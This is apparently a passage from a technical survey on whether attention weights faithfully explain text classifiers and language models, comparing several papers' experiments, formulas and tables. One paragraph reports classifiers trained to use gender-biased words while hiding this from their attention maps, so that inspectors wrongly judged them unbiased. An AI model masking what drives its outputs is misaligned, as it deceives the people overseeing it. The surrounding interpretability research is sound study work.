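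$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \sum_{\ell} \lambda(\ell) \sum_{h,i,j} A^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}\, d(b_i, b_j), \qquad \lambda(\ell) = \left(\frac{\ell}{11}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual next-token prediction loss, and $\ell$ and $h$ index the layers (from 0 to 11) and the heads. The distance $d$ between the blocks containing tokens $i$ and $j$ is zero if both tokens are in the same block. With Diederich's preferred value, $\beta = 5$, the penalty is negligible in the early layers and strong only in the last few. Diederich argues that the resulting attention directly contributes to the prediction, so there is "no gap between explanation and mechanism".

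Attention weights contribute to the computation whether or not a transformer is trained with the penalty. The penalty restricts where the weights fall but not what the hidden states contain. The early layers, where the penalty is negligible, can still mix information from the whole text into every block.

The measurements don't show much localisation either. With the preferred schedule, Diederich's "fidelity", the share of attention that respects the blocks, rose only from 0.119 to 0.194, and the average entropy of the attention distributions was 2.43 bits, against 2.42 without the penalty. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 7.57 to 7.87, probably because the penalty had so little effect. A uniform penalty across all layers raised fidelity to 0.509, but perplexity rose to 9.27.

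One worked example uses a sentence about a neural network that detects suspicious activity in a brain scan and triggers a safety alert. Fidelity was 0.62 in the first layer, which had no penalty, and 0.31 in the last, where the penalty was strongest. In the last layer, 58.4 percent of the attention from the final full stop went to the opening block, "The neural network", and 18.2 percent went to the full stop's own block. Diederich concludes that the model grounds its "final safety decision" in the subject and the safety clause. But GPT-2 is only predicting what follows a full stop, and much of the weight on the opening block could be there because transformers often attend to the first token regardless of its meaning.

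Diederich reports no deletion test and acknowledges that human studies are still needed to establish whether the patterns are interpretable. A simple test would replace words outside the blocks that the last layer attends to most. If the prediction changed substantially, those blocks would be leaving out words that the prediction depends on.

One design comes closer to closing the gap by restricting the model's input as well as its attention. In *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models*, Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues (2022) predict whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. BERT reads the premise with a single span of the hypothesis, and the rest of the hypothesis is masked. Small attention layers then give each span scores between 0 and 1, much like Rei and Søgaard's token scores. Annotators' rationales can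 supervise these scores.

At test time, fixed rules turn the scores into a label. They label the hypothesis a contradiction if any span scores above 0.5 for contradiction. Otherwise, they label it neutral if any span scores above 0.5 for neutral, and entailment if none does. For a premise about a man in a wetsuit leaving the water, only the hypothesis span "carrying a surfboard" scores as neutral, so it determines the label. Masking prevents the rest of the hypothesis from influencing that span's score. Accuracy is almost as high as an ordinary classifier's. The scores don't show which words in the span or the premise mattered.

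### Do attention maps help people?

Another test of an explanation is whether it helps people anticipate what a model will do. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, ran this test with 180 students divided into nine groups. All groups saw bird photographs and an image classifier's predictions. One group got no explanations, five got heat maps meant to show which image regions mattered, and three got other explanations, such as the concepts behind a prediction or the changes to an image that would alter it.

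Akula and Zhu defined justified positive trust as the share of the classifier's correct predictions that a person expected to be correct, and justified negative trust as the share of its errors that the person expected. Reliance combines the two. On all three measures, the groups with heat maps did not differ significantly from the group with no explanation. Two of the other kinds of explanation did significantly better than the heat maps. People rated the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 out of 9 for usefulness, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the other explanations.

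Akula and Zhu's title is stronger than their experiment can support, because none of the heat maps shows attention weights. The classifier, VGG-16, has no attention layer of the kind discussed here. The maps came from gradients, LIME and similar methods, which Akula and Zhu group as "attention based". They chose images because earlier studies had found that such maps agree with measures of importance, but they did not check this for their own classifier. With about 20 people per group, they could also have missed a modest benefit.

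The result is still relevant to highlighted text. A heat map marks a region but doesn't show how the classifier used it, and dark shading on the word "idiots" has the same limitation. Even if deletion tests confirmed that the word mattered, a moderator might not be able to predict how the model would classify the next post that contains it.

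## Replacing the attention weights of trained classifiers

Comparing the two versions of SHERLOCK could not isolate the effect of the attention weights, because the tagging loss also changed the hidden states. Jain and Wallace isolated it by taking trained text classifiers, replacing only the attention weights, and recalculating the prediction from the same hidden states. If a large weight on "waste" explains why a classifier labelled a film review negative, moving that weight to another word should change the prediction, but replacing the weights often barely changed it.

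Later in 2019, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They agreed that attention weights can mislead, but argued that overwriting them one text at a time doesn't show that the weights explain nothing. Most later work on the question starts from these two papers.

### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out

Most of Jain and Wallace's classifiers consist of a BiLSTM, which is a bidirectional recurrent network, followed by one attention distribution and an output layer. The texts range from film review sentences of about 19 words to hospital discharge summaries of about 1,900 words, from which the classifier predicted whether a patient had diabetes.

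Their first test leaves the weights alone. It ranks the words of a text by attention weight, ranks them again by input gradient or by leave-one-out, and compares the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of word pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. A $\tau$ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70 percent of pairs, and a $\tau$ of 0.1 means they agree on 55 percent. The table gives averages over texts, with a range where the classes differ. SST contains sentences from film reviews, IMDb contains whole reviews, and SNLI contains pairs of sentences. The 20 Newsgroups task is to tell baseball posts from hockey posts.

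| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDb | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

The averaging encoder in the last column processes each word separately, so its hidden states contain no information about neighbouring words. Jain and Wallace suspect that this explains the encoder's higher scores, since a BiLSTM's hidden states mix information from many words.

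Part of the gap arises because the gradients are computed with the attention weights held fixed. In the averaging encoder, a word can then affect the output only through its own hidden state, which the network multiplies by that word's weight. The gradient therefore includes the weight as a factor, so the two are likely to agree. Leave-one-out has no such built-in link to the weights, but its correlation with attention was also about 0.375 higher, on average, with the averaging encoder than with the BiLSTM.

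Kendall's $\tau$ is insensitive to the rank of any single word in a long text. In a discharge summary of 1,858 words, moving one word from the bottom of a ranking to the top changes $\tau$ by only about 0.002. A classifier could rely on a single mention of insulin, and attention could pick out that word perfectly, with almost no effect on $\tau$. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise, but point out that gradients and leave-one-out agree with each other better than either does with attention, usually by more than 0.2, although noise should affect all three. This only partly answers the objection, because gradients and leave-one-out both measure changes in the same output and may well agree on the order of words that hardly matter.

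### Two measures of change

The other tests need one measure for the change in the prediction and another for the change in the weights. For the prediction, Jain and Wallace use total variation distance (TVD), the same measure they apply to leave-one-out:

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_1, \hat y_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} |\hat y_{1c} - \hat y_{2c}|.$$

With two classes, this is just the change in the probability of either class. For the weights, they use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

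$$\text{JSD}(\alpha, \beta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \alpha_i \ln\frac{\alpha_i}{\mu_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \beta_i \ln\frac{\beta_i}{\mu_i}, \qquad \mu_i = \frac{\alpha_i + \beta_i}{2}.$$

The JSD is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2$ or about 0.69, when no token has weight in both. In the toy network from the first section, moving all the attention in "Meet me next month" to "me" gives a JSD of 0.55 and a TVD of 0.

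### Shuffled and adversarial weights

In the shuffling test, Jain and Wallace randomly reassigned each text's attention weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median TVD. For many texts the median was small even when one word had originally received most of the attention. For example, the classifier gave a negative film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time" a 0.01 probability of being positive. The review's heat map highlights "waste", but shuffling the weights changed the probability by a median of only 0.006.

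Random shuffles might miss very different attention weights that give almost the same output, so Jain and Wallace also used an optimiser to search for such weights, which they call adversarial. For each text, they sought the largest possible JSD from the original weights while allowing the output to change by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 in question answering. For many texts, the JSD came close to its maximum of 0.69. In the film review, the adversarial weights moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the probability stayed at 0.01.

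A fixed limit of 0.01 on the change in probability is much looser for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. The classifier computes a score and converts it to a probability with the logistic function. At a probability of 0.01, the score is −4.6, and it can rise to −3.9 or fall without limit while the probability changes by no more than 0.01. At a probability of 0.5, the score can move by only 0.04 in either direction. Some of the adversarial weights may therefore have changed the score substantially while staying within the limit. Measuring the change in the score would avoid this problem.

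The main exception was the diabetes classifier. When it predicted that a patient had the disease, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only weights fairly close to the originals. Very different weights gave nearly the same prediction when the classifier predicted no diabetes. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words are strong signs of diabetes and that the prediction drops when the classifier doesn't attend to them.

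The "weight times evidence" form used earlier for SHERLOCK shows how this could happen. Other words can reproduce the original score only if their evidence is strong enough. The invented cases below use a four-word text with a weight of 0.91 on the first word and 0.03 on each of the others, and leave out the constant term.

| Evidence at the four words | Probability with the original weights | After swapping the first two weights |
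|---|---|---|
| 6, −2, −2, −2 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| −2, −2, −2, −2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The first row resembles a patient with diabetes whose summary contains one word that indicates the disease, and the last row resembles a patient without diabetes. In the middle row, as in the toy network, the evidence may have come from a single word, but the encoder has copied it to every position.

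The middle row also applies to Jain and Wallace's film review. The hidden state at "was" can carry information about "waste", so the prediction may depend on "waste" under both sets of weights. Jain and Wallace don't account for this when they write that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing but criticized the experiments that replaced the attention weights. Their first objection is that a network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with all its others, and people read meaning into the weights because the network learned to attend to those words. The replacement weights don't come from that training. Jain and Wallace also searched for adversarial weights separately for each text, so they never showed that a single network would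 produce all of them. They had themselves noted that such weights might be unlikely under the trained attention parameters.

The second objection is that the existence of one explanation doesn't exclude others. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe attention as "an explanation; not the explanation". An average IMDb review has 179 words, and a two-class classifier reduces their hidden states to a single number, so unsurprisingly many sets of weights give the same result. They add that searching separately for each text makes such alternatives even easier to find.

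They also question some of the examples. In one question-answering text, John travelled to the garden and Sandra travelled to the garden, and the question is "Where is Sandra?" The original attention is on the word "garden" in the statement about Sandra, and the adversarial attention is on the same word in the statement about John. Since both words give the same answer, the output would not be expected to change much. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) uses this example to introduce the dispute.

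How much the first objection weakens Jain and Wallace's case depends on the claim being tested. Overwriting the weights directly tests the claim that a trained classifier labeled a review negative because its attention was on "waste", even though the classifier would never have produced the new weights by itself. But Jain and Wallace also call the adversarial weights equally plausible explanations. That claim requires a network that actually produces such weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter tried to train one. They also ran three other tests, all on the two-class tasks.

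### Uniform weights and random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the task needs attention before asking whether attention explains a prediction. They trained a second version of each classifier that gives every word the same weight. The table shows the F1 score for the positive class.

| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia (chronic or acute) | 0.938 | 0.899 |
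| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News (business or world) | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Uniform attention weights barely reduced performance on the two news datasets, so Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded both, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They treated SST as borderline. One of the excluded datasets, 20 Newsgroups, had the lowest correlation between attention weights and gradients among Jain and Wallace's classification tasks. On the four remaining datasets, the correlation is still only between 0.37 and 0.47.

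The test also shows less about an individual classifier than the slogan suggests. Like the spoken-request model in the previous section, the retrained version could adapt to equal weights, but a network that learned attention may still depend on it.

The next test measures how much attention varies without an adversary. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. The attention weights stayed similar on SST but varied widely on summaries for patients without diabetes. Jain and Wallace's very different weights for those summaries are therefore less impressive, since ordinary training produces much of the same variation. But the variation also counts against using the weights as explanations, because a heat map for such a patient would depend partly on the random starting values.

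Their appendix gives another baseline, from networks trained to reproduce the original classifier's predictions without being trained to match or avoid its attention weights. The average JSD from the original weights was between 0.04 and 0.10 on the four datasets. Networks free to attend anywhere thus tend to settle on similar weights.

### A whole network trained to attend elsewhere

To produce an adversary that is a working model, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new network $a$ against the original network $b$. For each text, the loss is

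$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b), \qquad \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b) = \sum_i \alpha_{a,i} \ln \frac{\alpha_{a,i}}{\alpha_{b,i}}.$$

The first term rewards the new network for matching the original's predictions, and the second rewards it for attention weights that differ from the original's. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on the second term. The adversary must use one set of parameters for every text, so it is far more constrained than a separate search for each text.

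The adversaries highlighted in the paper have an average JSD of at least 0.4 and matched the original classifiers' F1 scores on all four datasets. The full results include more extreme networks. The table compares the original classifiers with the adversaries trained at $\lambda = 0.001$.

| | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, original | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
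| F1, adversary | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| TVD between predictions | 0.051 | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| JSD between attention weights | 0.646 | 0.576 | 0.623 | 0.615 |

On IMDb, the adversary attends to largely different words, with a JSD of 0.615 out of a possible 0.69, and classifies as well as the original. This supports Jain and Wallace more strongly than the highlighted results do. On diabetes, the adversary scores below even the version with uniform weights (0.706). That fits the earlier finding that a few informative words matter there.

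Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the difference in predictions against the difference in attention and concede that most of the curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. But they argue that searching for new weights separately for each text greatly exaggerated the effect. In one IMDb review, which contains the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", the separate search put all the attention on a single arbitrary word, while their trained adversary gave several words weights above 0.1. Every version predicted a positive review with a probability above 0.998.

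### Reusing the weights in a word-level network

Wiegreffe and Pinter's remaining test asks whether the attended words are informative by themselves. They replaced the BiLSTM with a small network that processes each word without its neighbours, then combined the results using attention weights borrowed from another model. The borrowed weights stayed fixed while the small network learned everything else. These are its F1 scores:

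| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-level network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the small network did better with attention weights from the original BiLSTM than with weights it learned itself. With the BiLSTM's weights, it came close to the full BiLSTM's performance and matched it on IMDb. It did much worse with adversarial weights on three datasets, and on SST and IMDb they were worse than uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention training captures something meaningful about the words.

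The IMDb result is the most convincing, because the adversarial BiLSTM scored 0.905 while the small network scored only 0.700 with that BiLSTM's weights. The diabetes comparison is less fair, since that adversary had already lost accuracy. The adversarial weights did as well as the original ones on anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this outlier to a high share of positive cases and a few strongly predictive words, which kept the adversary's attention closer to the original's.

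Besides selecting words, the BiLSTM's attention weights may give the small network information about the label, because the BiLSTM reads the whole text before computing them. For example, if the BiLSTM tended to put attention on the last word in negative reviews, the small network could use that pattern whatever the last word was. Testing whether a classifier can predict the label from the weights alone would show how much this contributes.

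Even without such leakage, the test doesn't establish that the original BiLSTM's predictions depend on the attended words. On IMDb, the adversary's encoder probably carries information from predictive words to the positions the adversary attends to, in which case a heat map of its weights would be misleading. The original BiLSTM's encoder can do the same, and its heat map wouldn't show it. The test does show that ordinary training usually puts attention on words that help predict the label.

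### Settled points and the meaning of "explanation"

By the end of 2019, the two sides disagreed less about the facts than their papers' titles suggest. Both accepted that a BiLSTM's attention agrees only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out. They also accepted that networks with very different attention can make nearly the same predictions on several datasets, which Wiegreffe and Pinter say should give pause to anyone who looks to attention for the one true account of how a model links inputs and outputs. But their word-level test makes it hard to argue that learned weights are arbitrary.

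Whether an explanation must be exclusive depends on what it is for. If it only has to be plausible, a second plausible explanation doesn't undermine it. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that people would then have to judge the explanations, and that Jain and Wallace used no human judges. They accept that exclusivity is a well-defined requirement if an explanation has to show how the model gets from inputs to outputs. Under this definition, they say, several very different sets of attention weights for one prediction would mean that attention doesn't reveal how the model works.

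Exclusivity is nevertheless a stricter requirement than most readers of heat maps need. A review may contain "waste", "boring" and "awful", any of which would be enough for a negative prediction. Highlighting only "waste" then gives a true but incomplete reason. Jain and Wallace allow for this, though they would prefer a model to highlight every sufficient reason. The slogan "an explanation; not the explanation" is reasonable here, but it doesn't show that attention has found even one true reason, because attention might highlight "waste" while the classifier ignores that word and relies on "boring".

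*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys the literature that grew out of the exchange. Using a classification by Jacovi and Goldberg, it attributes part of the disagreement to the two sides comparing different things. Jain and Wallace compare explanations of similar decisions on a single text, while Wiegreffe and Pinter compare whole models.

The survey also reports a challenge to Jain and Wallace's correlation test, the one test that both sides had accepted. Neely and colleagues compared attention with several other methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, and found only slight agreement among any of them. They concluded that agreement between methods should not be a criterion, because a low correlation doesn't show which method is wrong. This considerably weakens the correlation test but doesn't affect the shuffling test, which compares the network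 only with itself.

Vashishth and colleagues, also covered in the survey, suggest that the answer varies by task. They argue that attention over a single text acts only as a gate, but that altering the weights in translation or sentence-pair tasks badly damages performance. They also found that attention in those tasks correlates with measures of importance. Jain and Wallace's results support this only in part. Their news question-answering model was hard to manipulate by shuffling, as Wiegreffe and Pinter point out, but its attention had a correlation of only 0.20 with gradients. On SNLI the correlation was no higher than on film reviews.

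The trained adversaries matter in practice because a developer could train one to hide a bias. In an experiment that Bibal and colleagues also describe, Pruthi and colleagues trained classifiers on gender-biased data and penalised attention to words such as pronouns. The classifiers still used those words, but their attention maps no longer showed this, so people who saw the maps wrongly concluded that the classifiers were unbiased.

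One of the survey's closing recommendations is to train attention to match human attention. The hate speech experiments in the previous section, most of which came after the survey, give little reason to expect that such training will make attention faithful.

### Can changing the weights support a causal claim?

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, argue that experiments of this kind cannot support causal explanations. They rely on the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which a causal explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if its causes had been different. Showing this requires a surgical intervention, which changes one cause while holding the others fixed. For example, if A affects both B and C, and B also affects C, we have to hold B fixed to learn how A affects C directly.

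Grimsley and colleagues argue that nobody can do this with attention, because the weights result from a long series of earlier calculations and the variables that matter lie partly outside the attention layer. They regard Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection as an informal version of the same point. They also criticise Jain and Wallace for treating counterintuitive weights as false explanations, since a causal relationship can be real and still look odd to people. They conclude that attention weights alone cannot causally explain a model's behaviour.

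The argument is persuasive about words but too strong about weights. When Jain and Wallace shuffle the weights, they explicitly leave the hidden states unchanged. This is easy in software, because the program can substitute new numbers at one step and run the rest as before. The experiment changes one cause of the output and holds the other fixed, which seems to be just what Woodward requires. The hidden states normally determine the weights, but an intervention is supposed to override whatever normally determines a variable.

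The experiment therefore supports a causal conclusion about the attention weights but not about the input words. Grimsley and colleagues are right that a heat map makes it easy to confuse the two.

They recommend looking for other kinds of explanation instead. For example, some philosophers accept mathematical explanations, such as the proof that nobody could cross all the bridges of Königsberg exactly once in a single walk. The algebraic results in this field are close to this kind of explanation, because they explain, without tracing any particular cause, why an output can stay the same under many sets of attention weights.

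### A mathematical defence of attention

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, try to solve the problem that many sets of attention weights can give the same context vector. Brunner and colleagues had shown that this happens once a text has more tokens than each hidden state has dimensions. Naim and Asher remove the part of the weights that has no effect on the context vector and call the remainder efficient attention. Any two sets of weights with the same context vector have the same efficient attention, so it could serve as a unique explanation.

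They improve on Brunner and colleagues' earlier version by ensuring that the efficient weights sum to 1. They also claim that these weights are never negative, but a small example contradicts this. For three tokens whose hidden states are the numbers 0, 1 and 2, with attention weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their method gives efficient weights of about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. These sum to 1 and produce the same context vector as the original weights, 0.03, but a negative weight can't be a share of attention.

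A larger difficulty is that efficient attention is unique for a given context vector, not for a given prediction. Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights only have to reproduce the prediction, which is one number in a two-class task, so they can produce a very different context vector. An average SST sentence has 19 words, far fewer than the 128 or more numbers in each hidden state, so in general its efficient weights are the same as its original weights. Converting two different sets of weights with the same prediction to efficient attention therefore leaves them different.

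Naim and Asher report that the original and adversarial weights have almost the same efficient attention. But on one of their own measures, the two are 0.33 apart for IMDb and 0.70 apart for 20 Newsgroups. They also suggest that uniform weights work well because efficient attention is itself nearly uniform. If so, it would be of little use for explaining which words drove a prediction.

### From recurrent classifiers to language models

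Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, judge that neither side of the original exchange had firm theoretical support. They analysed a single-layer transformer and derived formulas for what gradients and LIME measure in it. They favour such methods over raw attention weights. One reason is their opening example, a film review in which attention, unlike all the other methods, ranks "popular" as the most important word. Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't show that a word counts against the predicted class.

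Lopardo and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which different attention patterns arise without an adversary. In one case, transformers trained in the ordinary way to recognise correctly nested brackets reached very different solutions, and the attention pattern of a single layer could be nearly random while accuracy stayed high. This strengthens Jain and Wallace's case because these networks computed their own attention weights and were not trained to mislead.

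Both 2019 papers studied classifiers with one attention layer. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed attention in language models that generate text, and altered it far less drastically. They wanted to know whether articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model use earlier context because they receive attention. They added a constant $\delta$ to the attention scores of these tokens before the softmax, in every layer and head:

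$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j + \delta b_j)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k + \delta b_k)},$$

where $b_j$ is 1 for these tokens and 0 for all others.

With $\delta = 2$, average attention on the chosen tokens rose by 16 percent in OPT-1.3B and 24 percent in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The extra attention had no effect on how well GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA model used context. It seemed to harm a larger LLaMA model, though this evidence is preliminary, and its effects on OPT roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya measured the increase at a distance of 5 tokens, but the tests that found no effect covered distances of 40 to 90. Attention may therefore have risen less at the longer distances, where it would have mattered.

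Changing the text had a clearer effect. Inserting commas at clause boundaries worsened the models' predictions less over distances of 40 to 80 tokens than inserting random content words did. The comparison isn't exact, because the content words went into random positions rather than clause boundaries. Still, the result is consistent with the paper's claim that a comma matters for what the model computes at its position rather than for how much attention it receives.

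### The dispute in recent work

Kadem and Zheng consider the original dispute resolved. They describe attention as a partial but useful signal that researchers have to check by intervening on the model. This is a sensible working rule that fits the evidence from both sides. They credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with the resolution, which is generous because that paper leaves open whether large weights on certain words lead a model to its prediction.

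Applied researchers still use the exclusivity argument. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case, and defends its attention weights as "an explanation; not the explanation". It then removes the sentences with the highest attention and checks whether the predictions change. This test provides evidence that the exclusivity argument does not, because it changes the text.

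Whether attention looks faithful in such checks can depend on how the experimenter removes words. *ICE* (2026) scores explanations of language models by how often they beat a random choice of words, so 50 percent is about chance. On one task with sentence pairs, attention in a Llama 3.2 model scored 86.4 percent when the test deleted words and 42.6 percent when it replaced them with retrieved text. For a Qwen model on the same task, the two scores were 77.3 and 77.5 percent.

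## Deleting the most attended words, and how encoders spread information

Jain and Wallace shuffled all of a text's attention weights at once, so their test couldn't show whether the word with the largest weight mattered more than the others. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, instead removed weights, first single weights, then several in order of size, and recorded when the classifier changed its decision. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but it seldom changed the decision. Attention was a much better guide to which words mattered when the encoder mixed less information between words, and later researchers tried to improve it by limiting that mixing.

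### Removing one weight

Serrano and Smith's classifiers sort questions from Yahoo Answers by topic, and reviews from IMDb, Yelp and Amazon by rating. Each task has five or ten classes. Half of the classifiers have a single attention distribution over all the words in a document. The others are hierarchical and attend to the words within each sentence to build its vector, then attend to the sentences. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention step, so in the hierarchical classifiers they removed whole sentences.

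To remove item $i$, Serrano and Smith set its weight to zero and divided the other weights by $1 - \alpha_i$, so that they still summed to 1. Without this rescaling, the context vector would shrink to a size that the classifier was not trained on. The hidden states stay fixed, so the test shows only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly. Serrano and Smith chose this as the lowest standard that attention might be expected to meet.

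Removing the item with the largest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random item. Most of the exceptions occurred when the two weights were almost equal. But even when the largest weight exceeded the random item's by 0.4, the two removals often had almost the same effect.

Decisions changed even less often. In the hierarchical classifiers with recurrent encoders, 84.2 to 89.6 percent of documents, depending on the dataset, kept the same predicted class after either removal. Removing the most attended sentence therefore changed the decision in at most 16 percent of documents, although the average document has only 4 to 16 sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that documents often repeat the evidence. For example, a question about sport may reveal its topic in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

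The output layer is linear, so the "weight times evidence" form applies here too. Removing item $i$, with evidence $r_i$, changes the score for a class by

$$-\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_j \alpha_j r_j.$$

A weight of 0.5 multiplies the difference $r_i - \bar r$ by 1, and a weight of 0.9 multiplies it by 9. But if the item's evidence equals the average, removing the item changes nothing, whatever its weight.

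### Removing weights until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention weight until the predicted class changed, whereas comprehensiveness measures the fall in probability. If attention ranks items well, removing a few should be enough to change the class. Ideally, they would have compared the items removed with the smallest set that changes the decision, but finding that set would mean trying every possible one, so they compared attention with three other removal orders.

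One order is random. Another ranks items by the gradient of the predicted class's probability $p_c$ with respect to each attention weight, and the last multiplies that gradient by the weight itself. With a linear output layer, the gradient works out as

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial \alpha_i} = p_c\Big(r_{ic} - \sum_k p_k r_{ik}\Big),$$

where $r_{ik}$ is the evidence for class $k$ at item $i$. The gradient order therefore ranks items by how strongly they favour the predicted class over the alternatives, and takes no account of their weights.

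In all 16 classifiers with an encoder, the documents where the gradient order needed fewer removals to flip the decision outnumbered those where the attention order needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of these classifiers, the gradient order needed fewer removals for more than half of all documents. Ordering by the product of gradient and attention weight often did slightly better still.

The gradient order has a built-in advantage because, unlike attention weights, it distinguishes evidence for the decision from evidence against it. A sentence can have a large attention weight because it supports a different rating, and removing it then strengthens the original decision. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that attention might do better if it only had to identify items that matter for some class, not necessarily the predicted one.

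The gradient's advantage also disappears when only one item is removed. In 14 of the 24 classifiers, removing the item with the largest gradient flipped the decision less often than removing the most attended item. An item can carry strong evidence but have too little attention weight for its removal alone to flip the decision. Choosing the item by the product of gradient and attention weight flipped the decision more often than choosing it by attention alone in all 24 classifiers.

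Many decisions stayed the same after a surprising number of removals, especially in classifiers with a recurrent encoder and a single attention distribution over hundreds of words. For some classifiers and removal orders, nearly all the items in the median document had to be removed before the decision changed. Serrano and Smith point out that even a correct explanation would be of little use if it consisted of hundreds of words.

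### Recurrent, convolutional and absent encoders

Serrano and Smith suspected that recurrent encoders copy evidence from a few informative words into the hidden states of many others. To test this, they also trained two other versions of each classifier. One used a convolutional encoder, which combines each word only with its one or two nearest neighbours on either side. The other had no encoder, so attention worked directly on the word embeddings.

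Suppose, for example, that a classifier reads "The plot is dull" and calls a review negative if the weighted average of the evidence is above 1. Only "dull" carries evidence of its own, with a value of 4. In this example, a convolutional encoder adds 0.9 times the next word's evidence to each position, while a recurrent encoder reads from right to left and passes on 0.9 times the evidence it has collected at each step.

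| Word | Attention weight | Evidence, no encoder | Evidence, convolutional | Evidence, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |
| plot | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| is | 0.10 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| dull | 0.70 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Removals needed, attention order | | 1 | 3 | no flip |
| Removals needed, gradient order | | 1 | 2 | no flip |

With the convolutional encoder, removing the weight on "dull" leaves an average of 1.2, because the hidden state at "is" still carries evidence from "dull". In the attention order, "plot" is removed next, which raises the average to 2.4. In the gradient order, "is" is removed next, which flips the decision. With the recurrent encoder, the hidden state at any remaining word carries enough evidence to keep the review negative. Deleting "dull" from the text itself, however, would flip the decision in all three classifiers.

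The experiments fit this explanation. Among the classifiers with one attention distribution, decisions flipped after far fewer deletions with a convolutional encoder than with a recurrent one, and after fewer still with no encoder. The hierarchical classifiers showed the same pattern more weakly, probably because two neighbouring sentences on either side make up much of a document with only a few sentences. Without an encoder, the attention order generally did at least as well as the gradient order.

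Some of the earlier flips occurred because decisions made without an encoder were less stable to begin with, as random removals also flipped them sooner. This was most noticeable on Amazon reviews, where accuracy was 56.6 percent with a recurrent encoder, 54.4 percent with a convolutional one and 50.2 percent with none. The improvement of attention relative to the gradient is therefore better evidence about mixing than the number of removals alone.

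Serrano and Smith studied only classification. They note that their test would be too crude for translation or text generation, where almost any change might alter the most likely word. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) has since also applied decision-flip tests to classifiers built on BERT.

### Sparser attention weights

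The softmax gives every word some weight, so one might hope to improve explanations by forcing most weights to zero. A function called sparsemax does this by choosing the valid set of weights closest to the attention scores $e$:

$$\alpha = \arg\min_{p}\, \lVert p - e \rVert^2, \qquad p_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i p_i = 1.$$

In the toy network from the first section, the scores for "Meet me next month" were 0.5, 0, 1 and 2. Softmax gave "month" a weight of 0.58, while sparsemax gives it a weight of 1 and the other words 0. The prediction is the same either way, because every hidden state in that network holds the same information about "month".

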